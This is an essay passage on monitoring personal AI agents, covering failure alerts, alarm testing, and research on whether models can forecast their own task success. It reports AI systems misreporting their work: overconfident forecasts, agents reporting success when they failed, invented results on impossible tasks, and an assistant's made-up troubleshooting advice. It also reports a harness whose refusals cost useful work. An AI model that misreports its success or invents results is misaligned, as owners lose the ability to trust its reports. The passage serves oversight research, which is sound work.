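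Estimates of the false alarm rate in hospitals vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86 to 99.5 percent for patient monitors, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that found 15.3 percent. Part of the gap may come from whether researchers count accurate alarms that require no action as false. The harm is easier to establish. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse describes a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped after someone had silenced the alarm. Staff noticed late, and the patient recovered less well than they had hoped.

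### What to put in a failure notice

An owner who gets few notices can afford to read each one properly, so each should contain enough to act on. Suppose an agent reads a planted calendar event every other morning to test its access. On Thursday the test fails. A useful notice would be:

> The agent can't read your calendar because its login has expired. The last successful test was at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, so the briefings on Tuesday and Wednesday may have left out appointments. Two things you asked for are at risk: sending Priya your free times by noon today, and reminding you of tomorrow's 10 a.m. meeting. You can fix this by logging in again under Settings, Calendar. If you can't do that before noon, you would need to write to Priya yourself.

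The notice gives the time of the last successful test because the login could have failed at any point after it, which makes every result that has used the calendar since then suspect. With a daily test, only one briefing would have been suspect. The harness needs a record of which tools each job used to list the suspect results, and a record of commitments to list the promises at risk. Anyone else who has already received a suspect result, such as an accountant, also needs a correction.

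Renze recommends putting the remedy in the alert, including the exact command that restarts the program, so that nobody has to look it up while the system is down. This works when the cause is known. If it isn't, the notice should give the original error text and say that the cause is unknown, because a confident guess could lead the owner to change the wrong setting. Ordinary software should fill in the notice from a template. The assistant's invented advice about disk permissions is a good reason to keep alerts out of the model's conversation as well, unless the software clearly labels them.

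### Getting the notice to someone

A failure alert must not depend on the part that has failed. The gateway that carried messages to and from Wu's assistant once went down for nine hours, and three alarms failed to report it. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program detected the outage but only logged it, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was working. Alerts about the gateway now travel by a route that doesn't use it.

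In OpenClaw, automations created through the quick-start options stay internal unless the user chooses an announcement and a destination, so an owner who accepts the defaults may never receive a message from them. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes better record-keeping in its Hermes agent, which distinguishes jobs with confirmed delivery from those whose message is still waiting or has failed. Even a confirmed delivery doesn't mean anyone has read the message, so agents should ask for a reply to urgent notices.

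A personal agent could sort its notices like this:

| Urgency | Example | How the owner hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | A payment due today can't go out | A phone alert that asks for a reply, then a call to a second person if none comes |
| Today | The calendar login has expired | One chat message, and a line in each briefing until someone fixes it |
| Eventually | A retry worked, or the backup model took over briefly | A weekly summary |

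Exact checks, such as the catalogue test, can justify an immediate alert because they almost never fail on correct data. A possible problem flagged by a judge usually belongs in the summary, or should first trigger a more reliable check. When several people share an agent, each kind of notice needs a specific person responsible for it. A doctor in the Swedish study described alarms going unanswered because everyone nearby assumed they were someone else's responsibility.

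Repeated alerts about the same fault should be limited, but not silenced permanently. Renze's health check should have sent one message when the program disappeared, perhaps a reminder some hours later, and another message when the program came back. Sentry, a service that monitors software, emails the owner when a scheduled job has been failing for 14 days and mutes the monitor after another 14 days. Muting reduces noise, but an owner who missed the email might take the silence to mean that the job had recovered. A muted fault should therefore stay on the weekly list until someone repairs it or retires the job.

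### Breaking the system on purpose

An alarm that never goes off may be broken, and the only way to find out is to cause the fault it is meant to catch. After the six-hour outage, Renze deliberately stopped the conversation program, and the new alert did not arrive because of a bug in the notification code. Wu's operators now introduce a violation for every new check, confirm that the check catches it, and then undo it. They also tested the whole system with 16 faults, ten of them copies of past incidents. The checks caught all 16, but only after the operators had added some for weaknesses that the first attempts exposed.

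For a personal agent, the tests could be quite simple:

| What to break | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent's main process during quiet hours | An alert arrives through a channel that doesn't use the agent |
| Cancel the login to a test calendar | A notice gives the last successful test and the suspect results |
| Remove a harmless job from the timetable | An alert arrives when the job's result is overdue |
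| Make a tool return a wrong value that a check should catch | The harness withholds the value and tells the owner |
| Pause the agent for a planned holiday | No alert |

The last test matters because agents are sometimes silent on purpose. Nous Research's Hermes agent, for instance, lets a job return a marker when it has nothing to send. A commenter on Renze's post suggested that an agent should record why it is idle and when it expects to resume. The monitor can then raise an alarm if that time passes without activity.

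The tester should watch the owner's phone, not the log, and time how long the notice takes to arrive. The message should not be marked as a test until it has arrived, because a test message may take a different route from a real one. The faults should be reversible and confined to test accounts, so that a failed drill doesn't delete real data or miss a real payment. If an alarm breaks at a random moment and the owner tests it once a month, it will stay broken for about 15 days on average before anyone finds out. Important alarms therefore need more frequent tests, and every alarm should be tested again after any change to the agent, its computer or its message channels.

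## Whether agents can predict which tasks they will finish

An alarm tells the owner about a job that has already failed. An agent that could predict the failure could decline the job, or suggest someone else for it, before anyone relied on the result. Any rule for accepting jobs therefore needs an estimate of the agent's chance of success, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent.

### When a task is worth accepting

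Suppose finishing a task brings a gain *G* and failing causes a loss *L*. If *p* is the chance of success, accepting the task brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of $30 and a loss of $20, the agent should accept if its chance of success is above 40 percent.

A new task can also delay work the agent has already accepted. Let *K* be the expected harm from this delay, which arises whether or not the new task succeeds. The threshold then rises to (*L* + *K*)/(*G* + *L*). If the new task adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the accountant gets no sales report, and a missing report costs $200, then *K* is $10 and the threshold is 60 percent. If *K* is larger than *G*, the agent should decline even a task it is certain to finish. The deadline test described earlier helps to estimate *K*. *K* should also include the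 cost of model calls, since that too arises either way.

Now suppose the agent overestimates its chances by 25 points on every task.

| True chance of success | Stated chance | Decision at a threshold of 60% | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | Accept | Gain of $5 |
| 50% | 75% | Accept | Loss of $5 |
| 30% | 55% | Decline | Loss of $15 |

The agent makes the right decision in the top and bottom rows, but it wrongly attempts tasks whose true chance of success is between 35 and 60 percent. In the middle row, for example, it expects to gain $7.50 but loses $5 on average. An owner who knew about the 25-point overestimate could correct for it by raising the threshold to 85 percent. This kind of correction would not help if the agent gave every task the same forecast.

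### Nine contracts at a dollar each

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta predict their own success. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

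In the second experiment, models had to use their forecasts to decide which tasks to take. A model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one, so a contract was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 50 percent. The model could see the results of the contracts it had already taken. Every model had previously solved half of the tasks and failed the other half, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

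By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and continued to earn almost nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, but their AUROC rose only slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not improve.

A simplified example shows how profits can rise without the model getting better at ranking tasks by how likely it is to finish them. Suppose a model gives a high forecast to 70 percent of the solvable tasks and 30 percent of the unsolvable ones, and a low forecast to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.7. It accepts any contract with a forecast above 80 percent, and a few failures lower all its forecasts by 10 percentage points.

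| | High forecast | Low forecast | Contracts accepted | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | 95% | 85% | All | $0 |
| After some failures | 85% | 75% | Half | 20 cents |

The ranking is the same in both rows, so the AUROC is still 0.7. The model earns more because its low forecasts now fall below the cut-off, and most of the tasks with those forecasts are unsolvable. It is still overconfident, because its average forecast is 80 percent and only half the tasks are solvable.

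In the real experiment, too, acceptance fell much more than the forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, meaning the models required better than even odds to risk a dollar. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their forecasts. For any given level of winnings, a single cut-off in the forecast reproduced nearly all of a model's choices, so the poor decisions came mainly from poor forecasts. However, each model wrote its forecast and decision in the same one-line reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

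### Newer models and harder tasks

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the experiment switched off reasoning in those that could reason before answering. Newer studies suggest that overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult coding tasks that required changes to several files, while *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) used 93 easier ones. Three closely related models appear in both studies, and the table gives the forecasts they made before starting.

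| Model | Forecast, harder tasks | Achieved | Forecast, easier tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder tasks) | 70% | 35% | 63% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 77% | 81% |

Only Claude's average forecast was lower for the harder tasks, and it fell by 13 points when the success rate fell by 54. The studies worded their questions differently, so small differences between the forecasts mean little. But these models' average forecasts seem to hardly reflect how hard a set of tasks is, which makes the models overconfident on hard tasks and sometimes underconfident on easy ones.

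Underconfidence can also make an agent turn down profitable work. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which a model took a job only if the price covered its expected costs, including a $2 penalty for failure. GPT-5.2 predicted a 63 percent chance of success on average. At that probability, it needed more than $1.15 to break even, but no buyer offered more than $1. At its real success rate, about 50 cents would have been enough. GPT-5.2 won 5 percent of its auctions and earned 0.6 cents per task, compared with 38.5 cents for a bidder that predicted every outcome correctly.

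GPT-5.2's low forecasts may have been partly reasonable, because they were for a single attempt, while the success rates came from a harness that let the model run tests and revise its work. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74 percent in that harness and 48 percent in a simpler one without test feedback. An agent can't forecast its success well unless it knows which tools it will have.

The models also badly underestimated how much work the tasks would take. GPT-5.2 estimated that it would use about 2,900 tokens per task but used about 25,000. An agent that uses such estimates to decide whether it can meet a deadline will accept far more work than it can finish in time.

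Recent models are still overconfident on difficult work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model chose 100 conjectures and put its chance of settling each at 50 percent or higher. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was a 61.7 percent chance of success, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 percent.

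The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were still useful for choosing problems. The agent solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75 percent or more, but only 5 of the other 70. If each attempt cost $10 and each solution were worth $100, attempting all 87 problems would bring in $900 and cost $870, for a profit of $30. Attempting only the top 17 would make a profit of $230. The exact gain is uncertain because the agent solved so few problems and some of the problems had closely related proofs.

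### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents' forecasts improve once they start work. Ten models attempted 499 longer coding tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and updated their forecasts after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success. Then their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

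Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent, running the same model, judge the work. It could read the files but couldn't run the code. They tried asking it before the work, after the work, and after the work with an instruction to search for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
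| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not help any of the three models rank the tasks and may have made them slightly worse at it. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. But with 100 tasks, none of the differences in AUROC between the first two methods is statistically significant.

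Estimates made during the work weren't much better. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters, below its real success rate. It fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a falling estimate was a poor reason to stop a task.

Asking the reviewer to search for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an agent added a field to a list of data for a library website to fetch, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85 percent chance of being correct. The reviewer that searched for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the field, and gave the change a 25 percent chance.

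For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so the model was no better at telling them apart. A simple recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match past results, corrected the overconfidence better than the search did. Since the AUROC was only 0.58, most of the recalibrated estimates were probably close to 35 percent, which is not much use for choosing between tasks. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on bad solutions than on good ones, though this difference could be due to chance. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

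*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for eight models from late 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models controlled an agent in simulated homes, on tasks such as washing its face and then eating bread. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered without an error message, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. The models predicted which of a task's requirements they would meet, updated the prediction as they worked, and judged the result at the end. All eight judged the result more accurately than they had predicted it, but they still generally overestimated what they had achieved.

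Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the feedback that builds up during a task and the shrinking number of actions that can still go wrong. Both factors also apply to coding, so they can't fully explain why the coding studies found something different. What the agent can see probably matters more. A camera image usually shows whether the bread is still on the table, but reading a program doesn't show whether it will pass tests the reviewer can't run. Their question was also easier, because a model that reported failing one requirement counted as correct if it had failed that requirement, and they tested newer models. Letting the reviewers in the coding study run the hidden tests would show how much accuracy depends on seeing results.

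Even in the simulated homes, the models often misjudged single steps. One agent told to eat bread ate an aubergine instead and was 96 percent sure that it had made progress. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points and the forecast became less accurate. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. An agent's claim that it is nearly finished is therefore a poor reason to give it more work.

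### Recognising a blocker and acting on it

Some tasks are impossible for any agent, and the right response is to say so. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered ordinary command-line tasks to make them impossible to complete properly. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Others had contradictory requirements or a problem that appeared only after the agent had started.

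GPT-5.5 recognised the blocker in 54 of 64 such tasks but handled only 26 properly. Proper handling meant formally abandoning the task, giving the right reason and not inventing a result. The other 28 cases may include some where the agent described the blocker but didn't file the formal notice. An owner whose software waits for that notice would still not have learned that the task had stopped.

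This seems to conflict with the contract experiment, where decisions closely followed forecasts. One difference is that the contract models decided immediately after stating a forecast, before doing any work. An agent that discovers a blocker halfway through has to abandon work in progress, and an ordinary harness doesn't make it decide again at that point. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where models often had more reliable information about their situation than their actions reflected.

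Chen and colleagues then improved the harness without retraining the model. In each of eight rounds, another copy of GPT-5.5 read the records of earlier runs and proposed three new versions with different instructions, checks or stopping rules. The software kept the version that scored best. When the score counted only proper responses to impossible tasks, it rose from 29 to 60 out of 64.

The published figures imply that the agent recognised 43 of the blockers in the first of these runs and 62 in the last. It responded properly to 67 percent of those it recognised in the first run and 97 percent in the last, so the new harness improved both recognition and action. A parallel search also rewarded completing ordinary tasks. Its accepted changes included new instructions and a check that made the agent decide again, before it could exit, whether the task was possible.

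These scores come from the same tasks the search used to choose the harness. In a second set of experiments, on customer service for an online shop, the researchers also tested the chosen harnesses on new tasks.

| Harness | Impossible tasks handled properly | Possible tasks completed | Possible tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 0 |
| Chosen for proper refusals only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 0 |
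| Chosen for refusals and completed work | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 0 |

The harness chosen for refusals alone was no better at refusing new impossible tasks and completed less than half as much useful work. The agent lost this work by attempting possible tasks and failing. It refused none of them, so an owner who checked only for unnecessary refusals would have missed the loss. Each figure comes from one run per task, so small differences mean nothing. None of the three harnesses handled any of the 11 new tasks in which the blocker appeared only after work had begun.

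### The model, the track record or the harness

The evidence is against letting models decide for themselves whether to accept high-stakes tasks, although this is the simplest arrangement. Their forecasts are often far from the truth, and they don't always act on them. Even giving a model an explicit confidence threshold for answering may not be enough. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold in its instructions. If the threshold rose by 10 points, the model's confidence would have to rise by about 15 points for it to be equally likely to answer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models asked for help even when this was certain to lower their score. When software outside the model chose between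 its answer and an expert's, the score rose by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question.

Showing models their track record makes their average forecast more accurate. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its success rate and past forecasts on the other tasks. The average forecast rose from 73 to 81 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79 percent. But average profit in the simulated auctions barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, because the models were still poor at telling which tasks they would fail. Recalibration similarly reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy for all eight models in the simulated homes, but it can't improve a model's ranking of tasks.

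Training may also improve the ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an older 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated probability equals the true chance of finishing. In a text-based household game, the typical gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 42 points to less than 12. The model became better at predicting from the first step which tasks it would fail, and an acceptance rule depends on this ability. It was less good at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, which would matter more for deciding when to stop.

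An owner can combine these sources by having the model make a forecast, using the record to correct it, and leaving the decision to the harness. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting room by Friday. The harness first checks that the agent has a booking tool and has time for the task before its other deadlines. The model then forecasts a 90 percent chance of success. In the record, the agent has finished 28 of 40 similar tasks with forecasts near 90 percent, so the harness uses 70 percent instead. With the gain, loss and $10 of harm to other work from the earlier example, the threshold is 60 percent, so the harness accepts the task. If the expected harm to other work were $20, the threshold would be 80 percent, and the harness would decline or ask the owner.

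An agent with 28 successes in only 40 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 82 percent, so the harness should use a figure near the lower end when a failure would have serious consequences. The record must count only results that a separate check has confirmed, because agents often report success when they have failed. It also applies only to the model and harness that produced it. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 74 percent in one harness and 48 percent in another. After a major update to either the model or the harness, older results should count for less.

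A record also lacks results for tasks the agent declined. If an early run of bad luck makes the harness refuse all travel bookings, it will never detect that the agent has become good at them. The harness could occasionally let the agent try such a task in a form that does no harm if it fails, such as preparing a booking for the owner to confirm.

The harness must also reconsider whether the task is possible after work begins, since some blockers appear only then. It could ask the model whenever a tool fails or a required file is missing. If the answer is no, the harness can stop the task and notify whoever is waiting for it. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that could file the formal notice itself, and a valid notice appeared in 53 of the 64 impossible tasks. They gave the harness no credit because they were measuring what the agent does. An owner wouldn't mind who wrote the notice,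 but would need to know how often such a harness also abandons tasks that the agent could have finished.
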